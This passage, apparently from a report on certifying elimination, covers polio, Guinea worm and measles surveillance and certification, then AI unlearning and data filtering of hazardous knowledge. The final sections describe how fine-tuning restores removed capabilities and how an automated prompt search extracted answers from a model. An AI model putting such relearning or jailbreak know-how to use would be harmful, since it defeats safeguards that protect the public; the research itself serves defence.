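Confidence reaches its limit when each month's new risk of importation cancels out the reassurance from that month's negative result. The limit is about 98% when monthly sensitivity is 5.4%, but only 82% when it is 0.6%, the same district's sensitivity at the stricter design prevalence. Once confidence is near the limit, waiting longer adds almost nothing, and only better surveillance or a lower risk of importation can raise confidence further.

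Sewage sampling has its own chain of steps. The infected person must live near a site and be shedding virus when someone takes a sample, the sample must be good enough, and the laboratory must find the virus in it. The researchers combine the two kinds of surveillance by multiplying their chances of missing the infection:

$$Se_{\text{total}} = 1 - (1 - Se_{\text{AFP}})(1 - Se_{\text{sewage}})$$

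This assumes that the two kinds of surveillance do not tend to fail in the same places. But war can disrupt both at once, and the estimates for the two were weakly correlated across Nigeria's districts. The true combined sensitivity is therefore probably somewhat lower than the formula gives.

To estimate sensitivity for the whole country, the researchers required the system to detect infection in just one of Nigeria's 774 districts. National sensitivity is therefore close to an average of the district figures, weighted towards higher-risk districts. Individual districts can differ hugely from that average. Sewage sampling had an estimated 96% chance of detecting infection in a given month in districts where the sites covered more than a tenth of the population, but the mean across all districts was 2.6%.

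The national estimate of monthly sensitivity for 2014 to 2016 was 5 to 9%, which is hard to reconcile with the worked example. Sewage sampling accounts for about 3 percentage points, but at a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000, even perfect reporting of paralysis would give a district with 150,000 children a sensitivity of only 0.7%. The researchers adjusted the chance of notification to each district's reporting rate and weighted districts by risk. The main text does not show how these adjustments explain the difference, so the method is easier to trust than the exact percentages it produced for Nigeria.

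### Nigeria's two silences

Nigeria found no wild poliovirus between August 2014 and June 2016. *Sub-national estimation of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of elimination* (Nightingale, 2024) counts 27,600 reports of acute flaccid paralysis and 1,027 sewage samples from those 23 months, all negative for the virus. WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015.

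At least one forecast from the time was too confident. Famulare's 2015 model, which Nightingale and colleagues discuss, used data up to March of that year and put the probability that wild poliovirus type 1 had gone from Nigeria at 84%. If the virus was still there, the model gave a more than 99% chance that a case would be detected by the end of 2015. No case was detected by then, but in July 2016 laboratories found the virus in paralysed patients from Borno, a northeastern state where armed conflict had made many communities inaccessible. Its closest known relative was a virus last seen in the region in 2013, so it had probably been spreading there undetected rather than arriving from abroad.

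For the same moment, Nightingale and colleagues' method gives an 85% probability that Nigeria was free of the virus (uncertainty range 77 to 90%). Paralysis surveillance alone would have given 75%, and sewage sampling alone 65%. A certifier who required 95% confidence would correctly have kept waiting.

After 2016 Nigeria greatly expanded its sewage sampling. Paralysis surveillance weakened somewhat, as reports fell from 18 to 6.7 per 100,000 children, but by mid-2018 sewage sampling was the more sensitive of the two. The probability of freedom passed 95% after 34 months, about two months sooner than in Eichner and Dietz's model. It was 98% in August 2020, when Africa's regional certification commission certified that transmission had stopped. Holding sensitivity constant and ignoring the new sewage sites would have added five months to the time needed to reach 95%.

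The method therefore gave a lower figure when the virus was still present and a higher one when it had gone. This is encouraging but weak evidence that it works, because the researchers knew both outcomes in advance, and two periods without detected cases in one country cannot show whether the right figure was 85% or 60%. The result also depends on the design prevalence. With a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the method would have passed 95% after about 12 months, while the virus was still spreading in Borno. The starting probability also made a substantial difference. The researchers assumed even odds, which they concede might be optimistic for a country that had found the virus only a month earlier.

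A more serious problem is that the method missed the disruption in Borno. Nightingale notes that it did not show up in the routine surveillance indicators and so had no effect on the estimates. The 85% figure stayed below 95% because surveillance had a low chance of detecting the virus nationwide. With excellent sewage sampling everywhere in Nigeria except the inaccessible parts of Borno, the method could have produced a much higher figure even though the virus was still there.

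The calculation treats every negative month as new evidence, which is reasonable only if surveillance has some chance each month of reaching the place where the virus is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any surviving virus is somewhere surveillance never reaches. If the virus is initially as likely to be gone as not, no number of negative months can raise the probability that it is gone above 91%. Raising it further would require searching the places surveillance has missed. Repeating the same tests on an AI model has the same limit if nobody has tried the attack that would work.

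### Why the polio commission gave up the three-year rule

The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication (GCC) used to require three years without a detection of wild virus. Accounts of the rule's origin differ. Nightingale and colleagues trace it to Eichner and Dietz's simulations. According to GCC's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission* (2022), the Region of the Americas chose three years based on experience with smallpox, allowing for polio infections that do not paralyse, and the other regions followed. The report acknowledges that the figure had "little scientific basis", although later modelling suggested it was about right. The two accounts are compatible if the rule came first and the simulations later gave people a reason to keep it.

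The rule applied equally to all three types of poliovirus, although a type 2 infection is a tenth as likely to cause paralysis as a type 1 infection. It required surveillance to meet the targets but otherwise ignored how sensitive it was. If the virus is equally likely to be present or absent at the start and is not reintroduced, three years of negative results give a 59% probability that it is absent when surveillance has a 1% chance of detecting it each month if present, and 98% when that chance is 10%.

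In 2021 GCC began to review the rule with an eight-member expert group. Three independent teams of modellers supplied evidence about Pakistan and Afghanistan, the last two countries where wild polio is endemic. They found that a shorter period could be justified if surveillance was good enough. The group voted unanimously to drop the fixed period, and GCC agreed in June 2022. It now requires a period of at least two years, whose length depends on the quality of surveillance, the risk in groups that surveillance reaches poorly or not at all, and other evidence such as genetic analysis of the last chains of transmission. GCC also asked for detailed reviews every six months so that it could judge the evidence as it came in.

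Better tools were one reason for the change. Many countries now sample sewage, but the Americas had stopped polio without it. Genetic analysis can also show how closely a newly found virus is related to earlier ones, and a virus with no close known relative has probably been spreading unseen for some time. GCC's chair, David Salisbury, gave another reason in GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* (2022), arguing that political conditions affect health systems so differently that GCC should examine each area individually.

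The new rule makes better use of the evidence but leaves more to judgement. Anyone can check whether three years have passed, but deciding whether surveillance was good enough takes expertise and leaves more room for pressure from people who want an early certificate. The expert group had some ties to the campaign, since its members included the director of the Gates Foundation's polio team and the head of polio work for the WHO region that contains both endemic countries. The two-year minimum provides some protection, though it would seldom be long enough on its own. Starting from even odds, 24 negative months give 95% confidence only if monthly sensitivity is at least 11.5%, which is close to the highest estimate for Nigeria between 2016 and 2020.

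The flexible rule has not brought certification any closer, because transmission has not stopped. GPEI had already moved its target for certifying wild polio eradication to 2027. In November 2025, according to GCC's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission*, the virus was spreading extensively throughout Pakistan and in southern Afghanistan, and GCC thought it "highly unlikely" that transmission would end by the close of 2026. Even if it did, certification could not come before 2029, which fits the two-year minimum, since that would run until the end of 2028. GCC planned to update its position after the low-transmission season ended in May–June 2026.

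Karachi shows why the GCC could not rely on case numbers. The city had reported no cases of paralysis from wild polio in 2025, but the virus kept turning up in its sewage. Most of these viruses were genetically related, which indicated that the virus was still spreading within the city.

Part of the surveillance in Afghanistan had stopped producing results. The closure of the border with Pakistan had prevented staff from sending stool and sewage samples to the reference laboratory in Islamabad since 12 October 2025. Health workers were still collecting samples, but a month of untested samples cannot count towards certification as a negative month. GCC asked for urgent action to resume testing and clear the backlog. It also proposed guidance for the regions it had already certified, which will have to show that they are still free of wild type 1 virus and that they would have detected it if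 it had been circulating.

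## What do certifiers do about reservoirs, stored virus and returning disease?

Even good surveillance of people can miss a pathogen that survives in animals, in a patient who carries it for years or in a laboratory freezer. Travellers can also bring a disease back to a country that has eliminated it. Certifiers now have rules for all of these dangers, but they wrote or tightened several of them only after an infection turned up where nobody was looking.

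### Guinea worm in dogs

People catch Guinea worm disease by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans infected with the worm's larvae. About a year later a female worm, up to a metre long, breaks through the skin, usually on a leg or foot. Many patients cool the burning wound in water, where the worm releases new larvae. No vaccine or drug exists for it. National programmes hand out cloth filters, treat ponds with Abate to kill the crustaceans, and keep patients out of the water until the whole worm has emerged.

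Campaigners chose Guinea worm for eradication partly because they believed it depended on people, which is one of Dowdle's requirements. From 2012, health workers in Chad found the same worm in many dogs. In 2025, countries reported 10 human cases, the fewest ever, but 684 infected animals, 622 of them dogs, according to *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026) from The Carter Center, an American charity that supports the national programmes.

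WHO now certifies a country only after at least three years in a row without an infection in people or animals, which covers about three generations of worms. Angola has reported no human case for five years, so it would have passed a three-year test that counted only people, but it found 70 infected dogs in 2025, up from 39 the year before.

Cameroon stopped Guinea worm transmission in 1997, and WHO certified the country free of the disease in 2007. In 2019 it found the worm again, imported from neighbouring Chad. By 2025 Cameroon had 445 of the world's 694 recorded infections, in 418 dogs and 27 cats. It has had only three human cases since the worm returned, so a health service that looked only for sick people would have missed almost all the infections.

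The 2007 finding may well have been correct at the time, because Cameroon had gone ten years without a case and the later worms came from abroad. But the certification was based on human cases, so it did not reveal a reservoir in dogs across the border.

Animal hosts ended the plan to eradicate yellow fever, but the Guinea worm programme continues despite them. Nobody can vaccinate or confine wild monkeys across a continent, whereas owners can tie up their dogs and bury fish waste so that animals do not eat infected scraps. All of Cameroon's infections in 2025 were in 19 villages in one district, where floods the year before had kept owners from tying up their dogs. After the programme stepped up its work, provisional counts fell from 151 infections in the first quarter of 2025 to 52 in the first quarter of 2026.

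Wild animals are harder to monitor than dogs, which their owners can check every day. Somebody has to trap a wildcat or find it dead to learn whether it is infected. In 2025 South Sudan found unemerged worms in 13 wild animals, mostly wildcats and serval cats, and Ethiopia found five in a baboon. The world total of 684 excludes these animals. Genetic analysis in South Sudan found no separate lineage of worms in wildlife, which suggests that people, dogs and wild animals share one cycle of infection. If so, treating ponds and burying waste near villages and fishing camps may protect all of them.

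National programmes pay cash rewards for reports and investigate every rumour of a worm, much as the smallpox campaign did. The Carter Center's figures for 2025 show how unevenly this works:

| Country | Infections (people / animals) | Rumours received | People who knew of the reward | Endemic areas that teams could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 / 445 | 4,707 | 71% | 100% |
| Chad | 4 / 146 | 399,769 | 61% | 100% |
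| Angola | 0 / 70 | 145 | No figure | 100% |
| Mali | 0 / 17 | 1,130 | 86% | 76% |
| Ethiopia | 4 / 1 | 45,072 | 95% | 100% |
| South Sudan | 2 / 5 | 752,503 | 57% | 89% |

Many false alarms are a good sign, as when Indian searchers reported tens of thousands of chickenpox cases. South Sudan received more than 100,000 rumours for each infection it confirmed. Angola received about two per confirmed infection, so people there are probably reporting only the most obvious worms, and the 70 infected dogs are likely an undercount. The countries may define a rumour differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

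Sudan has reported no confirmed locally acquired case of Guinea worm since 2002 and has never found the worm in an animal, but WHO has not certified it. Insecurity weakens surveillance in seven south-western states, and only about 40% of the expected reports arrive through the national health information system. Sudan investigated 208 rumours in 2025. The Carter Center expects certification to depend largely on peace and access to the whole country.

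Sudan's 23 years without a local case of Guinea worm are weaker evidence that the disease is gone than western Africa's six years without smallpox, because Guinea worm can persist in a few villages and leaves no record like smallpox's pockmarks. In Mali, teams could reach only 76% of endemic localities in 2025, and genetic analysis suggests the programme missed a significant number of infections in 2023.

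### Polio from the vaccine

The polio campaign created some of its own reservoirs. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine soon dies out where most children are immune, but where few are, it can spread for months and regain the ability to paralyse. It is then called a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus, the kind that caused the outbreaks after the 2016 switch.

A vaccine virus can also survive in one person. Most people clear it within weeks, but some people with an inherited immune deficiency cannot and may shed it in their stool for years. They may have no polio symptoms, so their doctors have no reason to suspect it.

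In January 2025 a person in Algeria was paralysed by a vaccine-derived type 1 poliovirus. Genetic analysis linked the virus to one that had spread from an immune-deficient patient, and a sewage sample contained a related virus. GCC describes this as the first documented outbreak presumed to have started in such a patient. Investigators were still trying to determine how far the virus had spread in eastern Algeria and across the border in Tunisia.

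An outbreak of one case and one sewage sample is small, but it matters for certification because a country could stop every chain of transmission, pass several years of clean tests and still have a patient who could start another chain. Waiting longer would not solve this, because the patient might keep shedding the virus throughout, so someone has to find and test these patients.

Pakistan has 81 sites that test people with immune deficiencies for poliovirus. India has registered 340 such patients since January 2024 and found vaccine-derived virus in four, none of whom was still shedding it when GCC met in November 2025. GCC regards this screening as an important part of certifying that vaccine-derived viruses have gone, and it asks programmes to follow WHO's ethical guidance when they monitor patients who are shedding the virus. The only antiviral drug available for these patients is pocapavir,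 which is for compassionate use, meaning that doctors can give it outside a trial before regulators approve it.

Africa's certificate, issued in 2020, covers only wild poliovirus. In 2025 WHO's African region reported 147 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived type 2 virus in nine countries. GCC called the burden of paralysis "unacceptable", concluded that vaccine-derived viruses had in effect replaced the wild ones, and wants countries to treat them with the same urgency. Vaccine-derived virus paralyses children just as wild virus does, so a certificate that counts only wild virus can make a region look safer than it is.

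GCC also uses the vaccine-derived cases as evidence that the wild virus is gone, because the same stool and sewage tests would detect both. The cases serve as a positive control, but only for the places where they were found. Between 2022 and early November 2025, African laboratories detected 204 "orphan" polioviruses, mostly from Nigeria and Chad. These have no close known relatives, which suggests they spread undetected for a long time. Surveillance for either kind of virus may therefore not reach some communities around Lake Chad.

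The only lasting way to stop producing new vaccine-derived viruses is to stop using the oral vaccine. GCC lists what must happen first:

- It must certify that wild type 1 virus has been eradicated.
- It must certify that circulating vaccine-derived type 2 virus has been eliminated.
- There must have been no persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 1 or type 3 virus in the previous 24 months. An outbreak counts as persistent if it lasts more than six months.

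These conditions are much stricter than the six months' absence required before the 2016 switch. Planners also want vaccination campaigns in 46 countries before the oral vaccine is withdrawn, so that fewer children are unprotected if some of the virus remains.

Use of the oral vaccine is provisionally set to end in 2031, with preparatory campaigns starting in 2028. This depends on GPEI stopping both viruses on schedule, which is unlikely for wild polio, so the date will probably slip. Until the oral vaccine is withdrawn, it will keep protecting children from wild polio and occasionally cause new outbreaks.

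### Virus in freezers

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with the disease in England. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school and worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the smallpox virus. She died in September. Her mother caught a mild case from her and recovered.

A government inquiry under the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that Parker had caught a strain the laboratory was handling in late July. It thought the virus had most likely travelled through a service duct, but experts disputed this, and nobody has established the route with certainty. In 1979 a court acquitted the university of breaching safety law.

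The inquiry found that a British advisory group had inspected the laboratory twice and allowed the work to continue, although the facilities fell far short of what was required. WHO's inspectors had told Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, that it did not meet their standards, but had asked for only a few changes in procedure. Bedson had told WHO that the laboratory was doing less and less work with the virus, but it was doing more, because he was trying to finish his research before the laboratory closed at the end of the year. The inspectors had found the main weakness and still let the work continue, partly because of what Bedson had told them.

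The outbreak did not restart the two-year wait for certification, because the virus had come from a laboratory. But it strengthened WHO's existing case for reducing the number of stocks. About 75 laboratories had reported holding variola in the mid-1970s. In 1979 the Global Commission recommended that no more than four should keep it. Britain sent its remaining stock to CDC in 1982 and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983, which left the American and Russian collections. WHO depended on laboratories to declare what they had, and no laboratory had declared the vials found in Maryland in 2014.

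Polio is harder to contain than smallpox because the world will need live poliovirus for as long as it vaccinates against polio. Factories made smallpox vaccine from vaccinia, a different virus, so they didn't have to keep variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Manufacturers of the inactivated polio vaccine grow large quantities of poliovirus and then kill it. Countries that stop using the oral vaccine, which contains live virus, will rely on the inactivated vaccine and therefore depend more on factories that hold live poliovirus.

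Governments therefore designate certain laboratories and factories as "poliovirus-essential facilities". A national authority audits each one against WHO's containment standard, and a GCC working group reviews the result. Between 2018 and October 2025, the number of designated facilities fell from 102 in 30 countries to 71 in 21. South Africa destroyed the stock at the only designated facility in WHO's African region, so the region now has none.

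Certification of the remaining facilities is far behind schedule. All of them were supposed to have a full certificate of containment by the end of 2026, but by November 2025 only three had one, in Belgium, Denmark and South Korea. GCC expected the deadline to pass unmet unless work accelerated sharply. It was particularly concerned about three countries:

- The United States, with 22 designated facilities, had given GCC no information about the state of their containment.
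- China had seven, none of which had reached even the first stage, a certificate of participation.
- Romania had not set up a national authority, so nobody was overseeing its one facility.

These countries have 30 of the 71 facilities. Facilities without a certificate are not necessarily leaking virus, and some may be very safe. But GCC cannot tell which ones are safe unless governments supply the records, and it can only urge them to do so. GCC also names six countries in Europe, and Kosovo, where institutions other than the designated facilities still keep infectious material.

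### How a country loses its measles status

Measles is easier to notice than polio, because nearly everyone who catches it develops a rash. But travellers keep bringing it in, so no country can promise to have no cases. Elimination means that each imported outbreak dies out before it becomes established. Certifiers have to decide how long an outbreak can last before they count the disease as having returned.

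The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) is WHO's regional office for the Americas. Its *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission* defines a return as an unbroken chain of transmission, of one genotype and lineage, that lasts at least 12 months within a country or region. A genotype is a broad genetic family of the virus, and a lineage is a narrower branch of it.

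This definition does not depend on the number of cases. A country could have measles every month for years and keep its elimination status, as long as each chain of transmission began with a separate importation and ended within a year. The United States nearly lost its status in 2019, when an outbreak that began in under-vaccinated religious communities in New York took almost a year to stop.

Canada reached the limit first. The virus had been spreading there since October 2024, and PAHO (2025) announced in November 2025 that the whole region had therefore lost its elimination status. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the American outbreaks from 20 January 2025 and the Mexican ones from 1 February. The commission that monitors measles elimination invited both countries to an online review on 13 April 2026.

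In March, PAHO postponed that review from April to the commission's regular annual meeting in November to simplify the process, according to its *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *US Measles Elimination Status Review Postponed for ‘Technical Reasons’, Says WHO* noted that PAHO was keen to keep the United States as a partner after it left WHO. Shortly before the decision, the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin told Samantaroy (2026), in *US Stands To Lose Measles Elimination Status*, that only "raw political pressure on PAHO" could save the country's elimination status.

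The commission met from 10 to 13 November and examined the evidence in private. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘A very sad moment’* (2026), PAHO based its assessment of the United States on two analyses, one by CDC and the other by an independent group of measles experts. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the commission concluded the same genotype and lineage had spread without interruption for at least 12 months in the three countries. The commission recommended withdrawing the elimination status of all three. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, who makes the final decision, agreed and announced the withdrawal on 17 November.

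Genetic evidence was central because a year of cases may come from more than one chain of infection. A chain might die out in Texas before a traveller brings measles from Mexico to Utah, and neither American outbreak would need to have lasted a year. If the same lineage was spreading on both sides of the border, a test of genotype and lineage alone could not distinguish this from continuous spread within the United States. Investigators also need records of who infected whom, and whole-genome sequences of the virus can help show which cases are most closely related. In ABC News' *US, Mexico are on the verge of forfeiting a major health victory* (2026), the infectious disease doctor Amesh Adalja described the decision as "solely based on genetics", but PAHO's rule calls for both epidemiological and laboratory evidence.

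The American finding did not depend entirely on linking every outbreak back to January 2025. Utah's outbreak alone passed the one-year mark in June 2026, which is when researchers began to expect this result. The commission needs evidence that connects the cases, so a country with few sequences and poor records would be harder to judge, and weak surveillance could in principle help a government keep its status. A second analysis from outside experts reduces that risk, though they too may depend on samples and records that health authorities collected.

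Whatever the reason for the postponement, it left anyone who relied on the official list with outdated information for months. PAHO insists that the date of a meeting never changes when the 12 months begin, and the commission did eventually rule against the region's most powerful member. But EconoTimes' *U.S., Mexico and Bolivia Lose National Measles Elimination Status* (2026) gives 20 January 2025 as the start of the American chain, so the country kept its status for about ten months after it had met the criterion for losing it. Bolivia, whose chain began on 16 April 2025, kept its status for seven.

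PAHO attaches no formal penalty to losing the designation. CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said the loss would not change how federal officials dealt with outbreaks, since it is vaccination that protects people. She is right about that, but the designation is useful as a warning that does not depend on a government's own account of its performance. By 12 November 2026, CDC had counted 5,412 US cases that year, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. Vaccination among children starting school had fallen from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, below the 95% that health experts generally consider necessary to prevent outbreaks.

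To regain its status, a country must stop endemic transmission for at least 12 months and send PAHO a plan to correct what went wrong. It must also submit new evidence on vaccination, surveillance and its response to outbreaks, which the commission judges as strictly as a first application. Canada has stopped the chain of transmission that made it lose its status, but it has not yet regained that status.

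In practice, regaining status can take much longer than a year. Brazil lost its status in 2019, recorded its last endemic case in June 2022 and regained its status in November 2024. Venezuela also needed about five years. A country can lose its status after one bad year and spend several more regaining it, mostly on stopping the virus and proving that it has stopped.

### Plans made before the declaration

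When the Global Commission found in 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated, it also made 19 recommendations. It accepted that the finding might be wrong or that the virus might escape from a laboratory. It therefore advised WHO to keep stocks of freeze-dried vaccine in two countries, enough for 200 million people, along with the vaccinia strains needed to make more. WHO was also to keep an international register of rumours and help investigate suspected cases. This meant that a country could still get a sample from a suspicious rash tested in 1984, years after routine vaccination had ended.

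The Commission also wanted WHO to keep monitoring human monkeypox in Africa. Smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox, so ending vaccination would gradually leave more people susceptible. The disease, now called mpox, spread to more than 100 countries in 2022, though it is far less deadly than smallpox was.

A reserve of polio vaccine is more awkward. The inactivated vaccine protects people from paralysis but does less to stop the virus spreading through the gut, so countries still use live type 2 vaccine against type 2 outbreaks. Each campaign puts more live virus into communities where many children lack immunity. GPEI now uses a new version of the live vaccine, engineered to be less likely to become virulent again. GCC reports that supplies have stabilised, but shortages of money and poorly run campaigns still limit what the vaccine can achieve.

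PAHO initially made no lasting arrangement for judging whether measles had returned. It disbanded its first verification commission in 2016, soon after the Americas eliminated the disease, because it expected countries to sustain the result with their own budgets and PAHO's support. Venezuela lost its elimination status in 2018 and Brazil in early 2019. Andrus, Santos and colleagues recall in *Sustaining measles and rubella elimination through the Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission* that many officials considered the goal achieved and saw no reason for further effort. In January 2019, PAHO set up a permanent commission, which met seven times in its first year.

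Andrus and his co-authors serve on the new commission, so they have an interest in showing that it was needed. Vaccination coverage in the region had been falling since 2011. A commission could not have vaccinated anyone, but it could have warned governments early in the first outbreaks. PAHO also had to rebuild expertise afterwards that it had let go.

Polio programmes face the same temptation before eradication is complete. GCC warned in November 2025 that GPEI's resources were declining significantly and that the cuts threatened the quality of surveillance in 2026. European countries had already postponed most of their field reviews for lack of money and staff. India, which has had no wild polio since 2011, plans to move its polio surveillance into its general disease surveillance programme by March 2027. This may be a reasonable way to pay for decades of further surveillance, provided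 that health workers with many diseases to report still send in a stool sample from every paralysed child.

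## How are dangerous capabilities removed from AI models, and does the removal last?

A developer can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, or keep it out of the training text, which is called data filtering. Neither is necessarily permanent, especially in an open-weight model, which anyone can train further. Further training can teach a model what it lost or never learned, which researchers call relearning. They judge how durable a removal is by how much further training it takes to undo, measured in steps (single adjustments of the weights) or tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text).

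### Testing for knowledge close to the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. To avoid teaching anyone to make a weapon, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

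The experts held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the researchers used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, at least in that model.

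Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

Scores on the biology questions are hard to interpret because a model could do much better than chance without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

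A multiple-choice score near chance can also mislead. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using both multiple-choice and free-text questions. After one method, the model scored 27% on the multiple-choice questions, but 16% of its free-text answers still contained the correct answer, compared with 70% before unlearning. After another method, it scored 28% and only 2% of its free-text answers were correct, but it had largely lost the ability to write sensibly about the subject. In one example, it just repeated the same fragment. It also did worse on tests of instruction-following and mathematics.

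Of two models with almost the same score, one could still state some of the facts, and the other was broken in ways that had nothing to do with weapons. A model that had lost only its knowledge of hazardous biology might score somewhat above 25%, because it could still use tricks such as picking the longest answer.

### Scrambling what a finished model knows

The method that left 16% of the written answers correct was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the benchmark. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations that the later layers cannot use, while other text produces the same activations as before. It does this by making the following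 quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]}_{\text{scramble hazardous text}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\right]}_{\text{leave other text alone}}$$

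Here M(t) is the list of activations that one chosen layer produces for token t, in the new or the original model, and |x| is the number of tokens in a passage x. The vector **u** is a random direction, chosen once and kept fixed, and c sets how far to push along it. The first part is small when every hazardous passage produces nearly the same meaningless activations. The second part is small when activations on ordinary text have hardly changed, and α sets its weight.

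Li and colleagues took the hazardous biology text from the scientific papers behind the benchmark questions, but did not use the questions themselves. They used Wikipedia articles for the ordinary text. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge | Introductory virology |
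|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

General knowledge scores barely changed, and college biology scores fell by no more than five points. The losses were concentrated in the subjects closest to the targeted capabilities. Two of the three models fell to about chance on introductory virology, which a medical student would need, and all three lost between 20 and 38 points on ordinary computer security.

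RMU held up fairly well against people who could only type questions. An automated search took fewer than 50 rounds to find a prompt that made the original Yi-34B answer, but after 2,500 rounds it had found none that worked on the unlearned version. The test was small, with one question on each subject.

RMU's unlearning did not last through further training. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on text about computer security, its score recovered. They suggest that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning as the last step before deploying a model. They state that it does not address relearning in open-weight models.

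Later methods have improved on this only somewhat. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, 100 steps of further training on the removed subject weakened unlearning, though methods designed to resist relearning generally did better. Training for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics also weakened unlearning. A customer could therefore fine-tune an unlearned model for an innocent purpose and accidentally bring back some of the hazardous knowledge.

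### Leaving hazardous documents out

A model that was never trained on text about a subject should have no knowledge of it in its weights to uncover, so anyone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on weapons-related biology. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A second, much smaller model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, could then select which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

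The strict version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every suspect document. A milder version did the same in the main phase but used the second stage in a short final phase, where it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9%. The word list had caught 98% of the target documents in tests, but more than half of the documents it flagged in the more varied of two test sets were harmless.

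O'Brien and colleagues also changed the WMDP biology test to keep models from using shortcuts. They dropped every question that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone. In a separate version, the model had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

| Training text | Multiple choice without guessable questions | Each answer rated separately | Average on four general tests |
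|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Mild filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did no better than chance unless they could compare the answer options, in which case they scored clearly above it, probably because they had learned some general skill at multiple-choice questions. Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge, so there was not much for filtering to prevent. Filtering hardly reduced general performance, but that result covers abilities outside biology. Removing so many harmless documents could well keep a larger model from learning some useful biology.

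The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on papers about the removed subject. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles activations in roughly the way RMU does.

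These figures are much better than anything unlearning has achieved, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were first trained on. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount", and point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training material could be harder to obtain, and cite the $200,000 it cost to make WMDP. That figure is a loose guide at best, because Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing the questions, and an attacker would need training text instead.

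Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous documents that a user supplies. It targets dangerous knowledge and doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in the data.

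### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, so it may discard a long, useful article because of one paragraph, or keep a dangerous sentence because the text around it is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. The models they trained, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a proxy for the hazardous subject and biology as a proxy for the related knowledge they wanted to keep.

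Labelling tokens is difficult because the same word can belong to different subjects. "Virus" may be a medical or a computing term, depending on the words before and after it. Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample of text with a tool that breaks a larger model's activations into recognisable topics. They then used the sample to train a small classifier that reads in both directions and needs little enough compute to run over all the training text.

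The experiments used the labels in two ways. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original token.

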